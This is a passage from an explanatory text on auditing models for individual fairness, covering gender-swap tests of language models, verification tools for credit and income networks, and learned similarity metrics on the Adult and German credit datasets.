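Models also change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice with paraphrases as a baseline, and none of its gender effects could be distinguished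 from the effect of paraphrasing.

This is a good reason not to call every changed answer gender bias, but it is a weaker defence of the model under individual fairness. Different answers to two questions at distance zero are a violation whatever the cause, as with names that suggest both race and class. The paraphrased question arguably belongs at distance zero from the original too, in which case the changed answers in the baseline are also violations.

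The comparison can also confirm a bias. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%, but one answer was usually so much more probable than the other that the model's choice stayed the same. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, so the bias was clear only in the probabilities. An auditor can check those only when the model chooses from a fixed list of answers and its probabilities are visible.

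### Refusals and tone

The simplest measure for open-ended answers is whether the model answers at all. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi et al., 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B with 30 requests for career advice. Each request came from eight kinds of user, covering every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused anyone, so both would pass an audit that only counted refusals.

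They then measured tone by counting hedging expressions, such as "might" and "perhaps", and scoring how positive the language was. GPT-4 used 0.73 hedging expressions per 100 words in its answers to younger US-born men and 0.40 in its answers to older US-born women. In answers of about 150 words, that is a difference of about one hedging expression in every two answers. Llama's answers to older immigrant women were less positive than its answers to younger immigrant men, scoring 0.55 against 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1.

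The evidence for these gaps is thin. The researchers collected one answer per request from each user and did not correct for the number of comparisons. There were 112 comparisons (28 pairs of user types, two models and these two measures), so chance alone should make five or six look significant at the usual 5% level. The tables of the largest gaps contain three significant results. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues describe the findings as exploratory.

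The eight users also may not all belong at distance zero. A younger professional probably has less experience, and an immigrant may have visa restrictions, so a good adviser might be more cautious with either. The case for equal treatment is stronger for gender, but the largest hedging gaps were between users who differed in both gender and age.

Counting words cannot distinguish useful caution from condescension. Demir and colleagues instead had three language models grade each answer on its substance, the ability it assumes in the user, its tone, and whether it comments on race or gender without being asked. These grades are closer to what an auditor cares about, and they revealed failures that simpler tests missed. For example, one model trained to predict the same next word for both versions of a request did well on yes/no and multiple-choice tests but still inserted remarks about race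 or gender into its longer answers.

A grader can itself be biased, however. Demir and colleagues gave a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, the same answer to both versions of each request. It scored the answer higher for the version that mentioned a white person than for the one that mentioned a Black person 69.0% of the time, and higher for a man than for a woman 73.8% of the time. The reward model was not one of their three graders, but an auditor should run the same check on any model that grades answers, because a biased grader can score identical answers differently.

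## Credit and income models: allowing small differences in the other features

Models that score loan applications or predict income are easier to audit than chatbots. They output a single decision or score. Their inputs are numbers and categories, so an auditor can usually change the entry for race without changing what the other entries mean. The auditor can therefore look for matched pairs among all the records a model could receive, including records that describe no real applicant. The auditor can also count two people as similar when their incomes or debts are close but not equal.

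Researchers usually test these methods on two public datasets. Adult contains US census records for 32,561 people, and models trained on it predict whether each person earns more than $50,000. German credit describes 1,000 bank borrowers, and models trained on it classify them as good or bad credit risks.

### Searching every possible record

Galhotra and colleagues published an early search tool, Themis, in 2017. It generates random records, changes the sensitive attributes and checks whether the decision changes. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) uses the same standard of fairness, the zero-distance condition applied to yes/no decisions.

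Any violation that Themis finds is real, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. John and colleagues ran Themis with 50,000 samples on six German credit models and found no violations. Their own method found violations in two of the six, in less than ten seconds for one of them. If 50,000 independent random records produce no violation, an auditor can be 95% confident that violations affect less than about 0.006% of possible records. But Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, count more than 435 trillion possible German credit records, so violations could still affect up to about 26 billion of them.

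John and colleagues replaced random testing with an optimisation problem. They treat both records in a pair as unknowns, require them to be similar, and have a solver look for the pair whose outputs differ most. For linear models, the solver either produces a violation or proves that there is none. For more complicated models, it sometimes finishes without an answer. One linear model trained on Adult predicted a high income for a 60-year-old married white man with a bachelor's degree who worked eight hours a week in a professional job. Changing his race to "Other" changed the prediction to a low income.

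They also trained models on data with the protected attribute set to zero for everyone. The linear models trained this way all passed, but a more flexible one trained on Adult failed, probably because it still accepted race as an input and a real entry for race was unlike anything in its training data. A lender that blanks out race during training should therefore also blank it out when using the model.

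Neural networks are harder to check because each neuron can be on or off, and the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) gives a solver two copies of the same network and has it search for a matched pair that would get different decisions. To make the search manageable, the tool divides the possible records into regions and removes neurons that are always off within a region. Proving the network fair requires covering every region, although one violation is enough to prove it unfair. If the solver runs out of time, the tool also removes neurons that were never active in a simulation and that it classifies as unlikely to matter. Any proof it then finds applies to the reduced network, which the lender would have to use in place of the original.

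Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks from earlier research and from Kaggle, a website where people share models. Fairify found violations in 19 of them within 30 minutes each. With more time it found violations in three more, but it did not prove any of the 25 fair.

A single violation among trillions of records may not matter much in practice. One of Fairify's examples for Adult was a pair of 89-year-olds who worked 59 hours a week. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the input space is fair. Their tool, FairQuant, calculates the range of outputs a network can produce across a region, once for each value of the sensitive attribute. If both ranges fall on the same side of the cut-off, every matched pair in the region gets the same decision. Otherwise, the tool splits the region and tries again.

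A small hiring network illustrates this. Its inputs are gender, an interview score from 1 to 5 and up to five years of experience. There are 30 combinations of score and experience, each giving one matched pair of a man and a woman. For the 12 combinations with a score of 4 or 5, the output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. These outputs are all above the cut-off of 0, so the network approves everyone in this region, and FairQuant has therefore proved 12 of the 30 pairs (40%) fair.

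The table gives the results of both tools for German credit and Adult, with Fairify's longer runs included.

| Study | German credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Rajan | Violations in 4 of 5 networks, 1 unresolved (sex) | Violations in 10 of 12 networks, 2 unresolved (race) |
| Kim and colleagues | Violations in all 5 networks, with 32.67% to 99.80% of the input space proved fair (age) | Violations in all 12 networks, with 19.12% to 91.13% of the input space proved fair (gender) |

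FairQuant's percentages are minimums. In the Adult network with 19.12% proved fair, the other 80.87% was undecided, and much of it may be fair too. The percentages also weight every possible record equally, although real applicants are not spread evenly among them. A network could be fair for 99.80% of possible records and still treat many real borrowers unfairly if those borrowers were concentrated in the remaining 0.20%. Kim and colleagues say their method could easily use a realistic distribution instead, which would make the figure more useful to a regulator.

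### Building a model that passes

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) try to train networks that never violate the condition. They start with a network that Fairify has proved fair, which is easy to find because an untrained network barely responds to its inputs. During training, they randomly replace some people's sensitive attributes with other values. They choose the replacement probability so that any adjustments that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel out on average.

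They then changed the sensitive attribute of each person in the test data. With ordinary training, the decision stayed the same for about 96% to 97% of people in Adult, and for 88.5% (age) and 87% (gender) in German credit. Their method raised all of these figures to 100%. It hardly changed accuracy, which was 83.2% instead of 83.3% on Adult, and 75.0% to 75.5% instead of 75.5% on German credit.

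Zhang and Sun describe the trained networks as provably fair for every possible input, but their main theorem establishes only that a network is "expected to be individually fair" after each update. Adjustments that cancel on average may not cancel in a particular training run. They used Fairify to check the starting networks but not the trained ones. The test results are good evidence that violations are rare among people like those in the data, but an auditor who wants proof would still have to verify the trained network.

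Mohammadi and colleagues instead correct an existing network's decisions as it makes them. Their method runs the network on the applicant's record with every combination of sensitive attributes and returns the majority decision. If the network would approve the applicant under three combinations and reject them under one, the method approves everyone whose record differs only in those attributes. This guarantees that matched pairs get the same decision, and the lender doesn't have to retrain the network.

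Both methods aim for a model that behaves as if it did not use the sensitive attribute. A lender can get the same guarantee by leaving that attribute out of the model. Zhang and Sun do not compare their training method with such a model, so their results don't show which is more accurate. None of these approaches deals with proxies.

Matched pairs for sex are also a problem in German credit, because the dataset records sex and marital status as a single feature, with values such as "male, single" and "female, divorced/separated/married". Switching an applicant from the first value to the second changes his marital status as well as his sex. If the decision changes, the auditor can't tell which of the two caused it.

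### A tolerance for each feature

A matched-pair audit compares a Black applicant who earns $48,000 only with applicants of other races who earn exactly $48,000. It leaves out a white applicant who earns $48,100, even if the two are otherwise identical. Most people would call these applicants similar, and a lender would struggle to justify treating them very differently.

John and colleagues allow for such cases by setting a separate tolerance for each feature. Two records x and x′ are similar if

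|xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i,

where εᵢ is the largest difference the auditor will accept in feature i. For example, the auditor might accept differences of up to $3,000 in income and $1,500 in debt. An infinite tolerance means that the feature can differ by any amount, and a tolerance of zero means that it must be identical.

The matched pair is a special case of this rule. If the tolerance is infinite for race and zero for every other feature, the similar pairs are exactly the pairs of records that differ only in race, as under the zero/infinity metric. John and colleagues used settings of this kind in their experiments. If an auditor keeps the infinite tolerance for race and raises any other tolerance above zero, the rule still covers every matched pair but also covers other pairs, so the audit becomes stricter.

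The rule is easy to explain because each tolerance is in the feature's own units. Biswas and Rajan give the example of treating two people as similar if their ages differ by no more than five years. The rule is less suitable for categories, which John and colleagues convert into whole numbers. If occupations were coded 1 to 10, a tolerance of 1 would make occupation 4 similar to occupations 3 and 5 but not to occupation 9, even if the order of the codes meant nothing. This didn't affect their results, because they allowed no differences in the non-sensitive features.

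### How units and scaling change who is similar

The main alternative is to combine the differences into one distance. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, describe a family of weighted distances that includes

d(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ θᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² ),

where θᵢ is the weight on feature i. The sensitive attributes get a weight of zero, so two people who differ only in race are at distance zero. The auditor can choose the other weights by hand or estimate them from data, and then sets one tolerance ε for the total distance.

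In this formula, a feature's units affect its importance. Suppose applicant A is Black, earns $48,000 a year and owes $9,000. B is white, earns $51,000 and also owes $9,000. C is white, earns $48,000 and owes $10,500. Race has weight zero, and income and debt each have weight 1. The auditor could measure the amounts in dollars or divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies among the lender's applicants. At lender 1, the standard deviations are $30,000 for income and $5,000 for debt. At lender 2, they are $10,000 and $15,000.

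| Scale | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, with yearly income | 3,000 | 1,500 | C |
| Dollars, with monthly income | 250 | 1,500 | B |
| Standard deviations at lender 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | B |
| Standard deviations at lender 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | C |

Switching from yearly to monthly income makes B closer to A than C is, although nobody's finances have changed. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the effect of units but makes similarity depend on who else applies. With a tolerance of 0.20, A is similar to B but not to C at lender 1, and similar to C but not to B at lender 2. If either lender starts to attract richer applicants, the distances will change again. Choosing a scale therefore has the same effect as choosing weights, even when every feature has a weight of 1.

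A single distance is also stricter than separate tolerances when people differ slightly in several features. Suppose D earns $51,000 and owes $10,500. Under tolerances of $3,000 for income and $1,500 for debt, D barely counts as similar to A. If the auditor instead divides each difference by its tolerance and combines the results with the formula above, the distance is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. B and C are each at distance 1, so a limit of 1 includes them but excludes D. Two people who differed by the full tolerance in nine features would be at distance 3. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the auditor thinks small differences should add up, as they do in the combined distance.

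### Why every useful yes/no model fails

With any tolerance above zero, a yes/no model can fail even if it has no access to race. Suppose such a model rejects an applicant with an income of $30,000 but would approve the same applicant with $60,000. The auditor treats incomes within $500 of each other as similar, and makes copies of the application with incomes rising in $500 steps from $30,000 to $60,000. The model rejects the first copy and approves the last, so it must reject one copy and approve the next. Those two copies count as similar, so the different decisions violate the condition.

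A smaller tolerance doesn't help. If the model rejects at income a and approves at income b, the auditor can divide the gap between them into n equal steps, with n large enough that

|b − a| / n ≤ ε.

The decision must still change at one of the steps, even if the tolerance is one cent and the auditor needs three million steps.

The problem arises whenever the decision depends on a continuous feature that has a tolerance. If the auditor allows differences only in income, a model that uses only debt can still pass. But if all the non-sensitive features are continuous and have tolerances, a blind model passes only if it gives everyone the same decision. Kim and colleagues make this point about a tolerance wide enough to cover every possible input, but the argument above applies to any positive tolerance. Whole-number features have the same problem if the tolerance is at least one step, as with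 a five-year tolerance for age.

These violations are not evidence of racial bias. Because a blind model ignores race, the auditor can label the lower-income applicant Black and the higher-income applicant white, or the reverse, and find a violation either way. So requiring the two applicants to differ in race, as Biswas and Rajan do, doesn't solve the problem.

This makes some of Fairify's results hard to interpret. Biswas and Rajan ran two sets of searches with wider definitions of similarity. They settled 21 of the 25 networks in one set and 22 in the other, and found violations in all of them. In one search on Adult, they counted people as similar regardless of marital status. Any network that used marital status to decide at least one case would fail that search, whether or not it used race. An auditor can check whether race matters in a particular violation by giving both people the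 same race and running the model again. If the decisions still differ whichever race the auditor uses, the other features are enough to explain the violation.

### Comparing scores instead of decisions

One solution is to compare the model's scores before the lender applies a cut-off. Benussi and colleagues use the ε-δ version of individual fairness, in which the scores of any two people within distance ε may differ by at most δ. A score can change gradually with income, so a useful model can pass. For example, a logistic regression might add 0.1 to its total for every $1,000 of income before converting the total into a probability. The probability changes fastest around 0.5, where an extra $2,000 raises it by about 0.05. If the auditor allows income differences of up to $2,000 and no other differences, this model passes with δ at 0.05.

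The auditor must choose ε and δ together, because they limit how much the model's scores can differ between people who are far apart. There are 60 steps of $500 between incomes of $30,000 and $60,000, so the scores at the two ends can differ by at most 0.60 if δ is 0.01, and by at most 0.06 if δ is 0.001, however much income matters for repayment.

Benussi and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the largest score gap between any two similar people. They tested networks that did not receive the main sensitive features, using Adult, German credit and two other datasets. Once the tolerance reached 0.25 on their scale, the limit was above 0.5 for every network. They conclude that leaving out sensitive features is generally not enough to make a model fair. Such large gaps matter because two people with scores more than 0.5 apart must fall on opposite sides of a cut-off of 0.5. But these are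 upper limits, so the true gaps may be smaller. The calculation also covers every possible record, so the worst pair may not resemble any real applicants.

They also trained networks to have smaller gaps. In networks with more than one hidden layer, this reduced the limit by an average factor of more than 78,000 compared with leaving out the sensitive features. The improvement is hard to interpret if the lender uses the scores only to make yes/no decisions. A lender could replace every score s with

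0.5 + (s − 0.5) / 1,000.

This would make every gap a thousand times smaller but leave every decision at a cut-off of 0.5 unchanged. Benussi and colleagues did not do this, and their training may well have changed who was approved. But a smaller score gap alone does not show that anyone was treated more fairly. The gap is a more meaningful measure when the score directly affects people, such as by setting their interest rate.

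A limit on score gaps can also miss violations in matched pairs. If two people differ only in age and have scores of 0.501 and 0.499, the gap is tiny, but one gets the loan and the other doesn't. This may explain why, when Zhang and Sun tested Benussi and colleagues' training method on German credit, changing a person's age altered the decision in 16.5% of cases, compared with 11.5% for an ordinary network. An auditor who uses the ε-δ version should therefore check separately that matched pairs get identical decisions.

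### Certifying one applicant at a time

The other solution keeps yes/no decisions but assesses fairness for each applicant instead of for the whole model. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far an applicant's non-sensitive features could change, in any direction and with any value of the sensitive attribute, before the decision changed. This distance is the applicant's certificate, and it is larger for applicants further from the cut-off.

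The method converts the features to a common scale, then gives sensitive features a weight of zero and all other features a weight of 1. It sets the sensitive attribute to each possible value in turn and measures the distance from the applicant to the nearest point where the decision changes. The certificate is the smallest of these distances.

Suppose a lender calculates

0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt,

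with both features in standard deviations from the average. It subtracts 0.2 for foreign workers, the sensitive attribute that Yadav and colleagues use for German credit, and approves anyone with a total above zero. The distance to the cut-off is the size of the total divided by √(0.6² + 0.8²). That square root is 1, so the distance equals the size of the total. An applicant with income 1.0 and debt 0.125 has a total of 0.5 if they are not a foreign worker and 0.3 if they are. The two distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the certificate is 0.3. The lender would approve everyone less than 0.3 away from this applicant, whether or not they were foreign workers.

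A second applicant has income 0.5 and debt 0.25, which gives a total of 0.1 for a non-foreign worker and −0.1 for a foreign worker. Both distances are 0.1, so taking the smaller one gives a certificate of 0.1. But the lender approves one version of this applicant and rejects the other, so the correct certificate is zero. As published, neither the certification algorithm nor the full protocol compares the decisions for different values of the sensitive attribute. The method should check that the decisions agree before taking the smallest distance, and return zero if they don't.

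Even a correct certificate can be small for reasons unrelated to discrimination. In a blind model, the distance is the same for every value of the sensitive attribute, so the certificate measures only how close the applicant is to the cut-off. Yadav and colleagues found larger certificates when networks were trained with a penalty on large weights, and they treat this as evidence that the method distinguishes fair models from unfair ones. But the penalty tends to make a network less sensitive to all its inputs, so the certificates could have grown even if the role of gender or foreign-worker status had not changed. Reporting the distance and decision separately for each value of the sensitive attribute would be more useful to the applicant.

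A regulator could not fix this by requiring a minimum certificate for everyone. If every possible applicant needed a certificate of at least 0.1, nobody could be within 0.1 of the cut-off, so only a model that gave everyone the same decision would pass. The certificate is better suited to showing individual applicants how secure their decisions are.

### Proving the certificate without revealing the model

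Lenders often want to keep their models secret, so an applicant would normally have to trust the lender's calculation. FairProof avoids this with two cryptographic tools. Before using the model, the lender publishes a commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the network's weights but prevents the lender from changing them later without detection. For each applicant, the lender produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant check, without seeing the weights, that the lender used the committed ones to calculate the decision and the certificate. Together, the commitment and the proofs also prevent the lender from secretly using different models for different customers.

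A proof that covered the whole network would take too much computation. The networks in FairProof divide the possible inputs into regions with flat sides, and within each region the output is a linear function of the inputs. The method starts in the applicant's region and works outwards until it reaches a side where the decision changes, so the lender has to prove only those steps. To simplify the arithmetic, it measures the distance to the infinite plane that contains each side instead of to the side itself. This can make the reported distance too small but never too large.

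For German credit, generating a proof took an average of 1.17 minutes per applicant on an ordinary processor. The proof was 43.5 KB and took only seconds to check. The network had just six neurons in its hidden layers, and the generation time excludes 0.67 minutes of work the lender can do in advance. Generating a proof took 4.90 minutes per applicant when the six neurons were arranged differently, and about four minutes for the Adult networks. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models and suggest checking only a network's final layers. FairQuant analysed a network with 10,000 hidden neurons in under two minutes, but it needs access to the weights and gives no proof to individual applicants.

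The proof shows that the lender did the calculation correctly, but not that the distance is a good measure of similarity. Yadav and colleagues give every non-sensitive feature equal weight after scaling, so a one-standard-deviation difference in any feature counts the same, regardless of how much that feature matters for repayment or reveals about the applicant's sex or nationality.

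## Income prediction: learning which features stand in for gender and race

One non-sensitive feature in the Adult data records each person's position in the household. Its values include "husband" and "wife", so a model that never receives gender can still tell most married men from married women. An auditor could give this feature a weight of zero, but occupation, working hours and other features would still be weaker clues to gender. Some researchers therefore estimate from data which combinations of features stand in for gender or race, and learn a metric that ignores those combinations.

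### Impossible records

If an auditor changes only the gender in a married man's record, the result is a female husband. The Adult data come from a 1994 census survey, before any US state allowed same-sex marriage, so they contain almost no records like this, and the output of a model trained on them may mean little for such a record. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *fAux* that tests which alter a model's inputs risk producing records unlike the real data.

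Either test result is then hard to interpret. If the decision changes, the cause may be the contradiction in the record rather than gender. If the decision stays the same, the model may still be using gender through the word "husband", which the auditor left in place. For example, a model that ignores the gender entry but adds two points for husbands would pass, even though it gives a wife with the same job, education and hours two points fewer.

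The auditor can make a more realistic pair by changing both entries, so that a male husband becomes a female wife. This pair would expose the model's bias, but it goes beyond the zero-distance condition because the records now also differ in a non-sensitive feature. Treating them as identical assumes that being a husband rather than a wife should make no difference. Most people would probably accept that assumption, but they are less likely to accept a similar one about working hours, which also differ between men and women on average.

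### The sensitive subspace

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, find proxies for gender by fitting a logistic regression that predicts each person's gender from the other features. Its coefficients define a direction. Changing all the features in proportion to their coefficients makes a record look steadily more like a man's or a woman's. This direction and the entries for gender and race span the sensitive subspace, the set of differences that the metric ignores.

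Let P be the projection onto the sensitive subspace, which picks out the part of a difference that lies within it, and let I be the identity matrix. The squared distance between two records is

d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ (I − P) (x − x′).

Multiplying by I − P removes the sensitive part of the difference and keeps the rest. If the subspace has only one direction, given by a vector u of length 1, this becomes

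d(x, x′)² = |x − x′|² − (u · (x − x′))².

Consider an invented dataset of married people with two features. One is 1 for husbands and 0 for wives, and the other is weekly working hours, measured in standard deviations of 12 hours. Suppose the regression for gender gives u = (0.8, 0.6), because husbands are men and men work longer hours on average. The distance between two people is then

d = |0.6 × (difference in spouse entry) − 0.8 × (difference in hours)|.

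The table compares four people with a wife who works average hours. Nine hours is 0.75 standard deviations.

| Compared person | Difference in spouse entry | Difference in hours | Ordinary distance | Distance ignoring u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband, same hours | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Wife, nine more hours | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Husband, nine more hours | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Husband, nine fewer hours | 1 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

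The only person at distance zero from the wife is the husband who works nine hours more. The husband who works the same hours as she does is still 0.60 away, although he differs from her only in the proxy. This is because the metric ignores the typical combined difference between men and women in spouse entry and hours, not the spouse entry alone. An auditor could add the spouse entry to the subspace as a second direction, but in this dataset two directions cover every difference, so everyone would be at distance zero. With dozens of features the side effects would be smaller, but each added direction would still remove some information.

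In the Adult experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues learned a direction for gender but not for race. Their metric therefore ignores the race entry itself, but they did not look for proxies for race. The method needs the sensitive attribute only for the people used to fit the regression, so a lender that is not allowed to ask its applicants about gender could learn the metric from another sample.

### Learning from examples of similar people

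Mukherjee and colleagues describe two methods that start from examples of who is similar. FACE (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings) uses groups whose members should all get the same treatment. Differences within such a group should be irrelevant, so the method finds the directions in which the members differ most and ignores those directions.

EXPLORE (Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression) uses pairs that someone has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the probability of the label "comparable" is

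2 / (1 + eˢ),

where s is the squared distance between the two records. The probability is 1 at distance zero, about 0.54 when s is 1 and about 0.09 when s is 3. The method then looks for the metric that makes the actual labels most likely.

FACE usually works better when the groups are accurate, because it learns from a whole group at once. For example, most people would agree that a résumé screener should treat all first names alike. EXPLORE is safer when people disagree about who is comparable or when the examples also differ in relevant ways. If an auditor groups men and women who have the same job, but the men in each group work longer hours, FACE would learn to ignore hours as well as gender.

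Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on this error. Let r be the variation along the weakest sensitive direction divided by the largest variation from other causes. The error in the learned metric is at most

1 / (r − 1),

plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. If r is 5, the first term is 0.25. If r is 1.5, it is 2, which is no limit at all because this kind of error can never exceed 1. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce the first term. The auditor needs better-matched groups.

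The choice of examples also affects how far the metric generalises. Yurochkin and colleagues tested this with a model that scores words as positive or negative. They learned one set of directions from the 94 names used in the test and another from a long list of New York baby names. Training with the test names cut the gap between Black and white names from 7.01 to 0.11, while training with the baby names cut it to 0.30. But with the test names, the scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and the same sentence about Mexican food still differed by 1.11, compared with 0.23 with the baby names. An auditor who builds a metric from a few examples and tests the model on the same ones will probably overestimate the model's fairness.

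### Changing spouse, gender and race in Adult

Yurochkin and colleagues used their metric to train a model on 80% of 45,222 Adult records, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data. For each person, their method, sensitive subspace robustness, searches for a nearby record on which the model predicts poorly, then adjusts the model to predict that person's actual income from the altered record too. Changes within the sensitive subspace add no distance under the metric, so the model learns not to respond to them. For comparison, they tested projection, a simpler method that removes the sensitive subspace from the data and then trains an ordinary network.

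They ran two tests on each model. In the spouse test, they made two copies of every record, one marked "husband" and the other "wife", and counted how often both got the same prediction. In the other test, they made four copies, one for each combination of two genders and two race categories, and counted how often all four got the same prediction. The table also includes two models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained with a metric from EXPLORE. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on high earners and on low earners, which is useful here because only a quarter of the people earn more than $50,000.

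| Model | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction for husband and wife | Same prediction for all genders and races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% |
| Sensitive subspace robustness | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% |
| The same, EXPLORE metric, with gender | 79.4% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| The same, EXPLORE metric, without gender | 78.9% | 93.3% | 99.3% |

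Projection passes a matched-pair audit perfectly because its prediction never changes when only gender or race is changed, but it does change for 13.2% of people when "husband" becomes "wife". Sensitive subspace robustness lowers that figure to 6.6%, but its prediction changes for 1.6% of people in the matched-pair audit. An auditor who used the zero/infinity metric would therefore prefer projection. Adversarial debiasing, a group-fairness method, did worse than the ordinary network on both tests, much as it did on the COMPAS data.

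Sensitive subspace robustness lowers balanced accuracy by 4 points and ordinary accuracy from 81.3% to 78.7%, or about 26 more mistakes per thousand people. Projection barely lowers accuracy. Whether the extra loss is worthwhile depends on how much of the lost information was legitimate, which the accuracy figures don't measure. If employers underpaid some women in the data, a model that predicts their incomes accurately reproduces the underpayment.

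The spouse test, like the female husband, involves inconsistent records. One of the two copies always contradicts the person's recorded gender, and if the person never married, both contradict the marital status. The percentages are good evidence of how strongly a model responds to the spouse entry, but not of how often it would treat real husbands and wives differently. Yurochkin and colleagues cite the result as evidence that their method generalises, because the subspace doesn't include the husband and wife entries directly. But the regression for gender could use those entries and probably gave them large weights, so the improvement is not very surprising.

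The EXPLORE results depend on a questionable choice of labels. Mukherjee and colleagues labelled two people comparable if they were of opposite genders and in the same income group, and not comparable if they were in different income groups. A man who earns $55,000 and an equally qualified woman whose employer pays her $45,000 are therefore labelled not comparable, and the metric learns from that label. Labels based on human judgements of similarity would avoid this particular problem.

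Leaving gender out of the EXPLORE model made it more consistent across genders and races but less consistent between husbands and wives. One explanation is that without gender, the model relied more on the husband and wife features as a proxy. Mukherjee and colleagues still recommend leaving gender out because using it to predict income is so likely to introduce bias.

### An audit with a learned metric

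Maity and colleagues turned the same idea into a statistical test. The Adult models they audited don't use race or gender as inputs, so every model would automatically pass a matched-pair audit. To build the metric, they fitted one regression to predict gender and another to predict race from the remaining features. The metric ignores differences along both sets of coefficients.

The test starts from each person's real record and changes it in 500 small steps. Each step raises the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the person's actual income group. The search subtracts a penalty for changes in any direction except the ignored ones. The auditor then divides the final loss by the original loss and averages this ratio over everyone. The test rejects the model as unfair if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the average is above 1.25.

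The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Maity and colleagues invert this ratio and allow the loss to rise to at most five-fourths of its original value. They also run a second version of the test that compares error rates. The table gives averages over ten runs. The reductions method aims for similar error rates across groups.

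| Model | Balanced accuracy | Lower bound, loss ratio | Runs rejected | Lower bound, error ratio | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 | 2.26 | 10 |
| Projection | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 | 1.80 | 8 |
| Reductions | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 | 3.28 | 10 |
| Sensitive subspace robustness | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |

The ordinary network failed every time although it never received race or gender. The reductions method almost eliminated the gender gap in error rates but had the worst results on this test. On the COMPAS data, the test rejected projection in only two of ten runs, and the other three methods passed or failed as they did here.

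The loss ratio is hard to interpret, even with a threshold. If a model lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.98, the loss doubles. If it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.45, the loss rises by only 15%, even though the second change is five times as large and more likely to alter a decision. The four-fifths rule concerns selection rates, so it gives little support for a limit on this ratio. The error-rate version is easier to defend, and the two versions give similar results here.

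The search can also produce impossible records, because it treats every feature as a continuous number and never rounds the result. For example, it can change a wife's record so that the "husband" feature, which should be 0 or 1, equals 0.4. A large ratio is therefore evidence of how a model responds along certain directions, but it doesn't prove that the model would treat two real people differently. The auditor also needs to know how the model's output responds to tiny changes in its inputs, which usually requires access to its weights, so Maity and colleagues recommend the test mainly for a company's own investigators.

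### When a proxy is also relevant

In the two-feature example, a husband who works nine hours more than a wife is at distance zero from her. A model that predicts a higher income for him violates individual fairness under that metric, even if both spouses are paid by the hour at the same rate. Working hours are a proxy for gender in these data, but they also help determine income. The regression for gender cannot separate these two roles, because it measures only how well a feature predicts gender.

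The rejection of the ordinary network is hard to interpret because almost anything that predicts income well will also be related to gender. In the Adult data, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. Some of the network's violations may come from the spouse entry and others from hours or occupation, but the test gives a single ratio for all of them. An auditor could run the test again with hours held fixed and report how much of the ratio remains.

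Castiglione and colleagues make a similar objection to tests based on similarity metrics. In their example, a credit card company may be justified in treating two "similar" customers differently if they differ in a feature that matters to the business. Their own test trains a second model to predict gender, then checks whether the features that most affect a real person's predicted gender also most affect the decision about them. If so, it flags the decision. The test needs no metric and doesn't alter any records.

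The comparison used eight artificial datasets with controlled bias. Each test was scored on how well it ranked unfair decisions above fair ones, with 1 being a perfect score. Maity and colleagues' search scored between 0.40 and 0.82, and the best overall version of the new test scored between 0.82 and 1.00. However, the new test became unreliable when the bias was weak.

This comparison favours the new test, because Castiglione and colleagues count a decision as unfair if it depends on anything that the protected attribute influences. By that definition, if gender influences working hours, a fair model may not use working hours, so the new test would flag the hourly workers too. Even if a second model replaces the metric, auditors must still decide which differences are legitimate, which takes a moral judgement and often a causal account of why the feature differs between groups.

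### How errors in the metric change the result

A learned metric is an estimate, so its directions will be slightly wrong. Suppose a fair model uses only hours worked, and an auditor means to ignore only the spouse entry but gets the direction wrong by 5 degrees. The metric then assigns zero distance to a move of three units along the wrong direction, but that move also changes hours by 3 × sin 5°, or about 0.26 standard deviations. At 10 degrees, the change is 0.52. The auditor will see the loss rise and may blame the model for an error in the metric.

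Maity and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation with errors of 5 and 10 degrees. The test began to reject models that relied heavily on the legitimate feature, though it still generally accepted models that ignored the sensitive one. The same problem may explain why projection failed on the Adult data, where they learned the projection directions from the training data and the audit directions from the test data. If the two sets of directions had been identical, free moves could not have affected the model.

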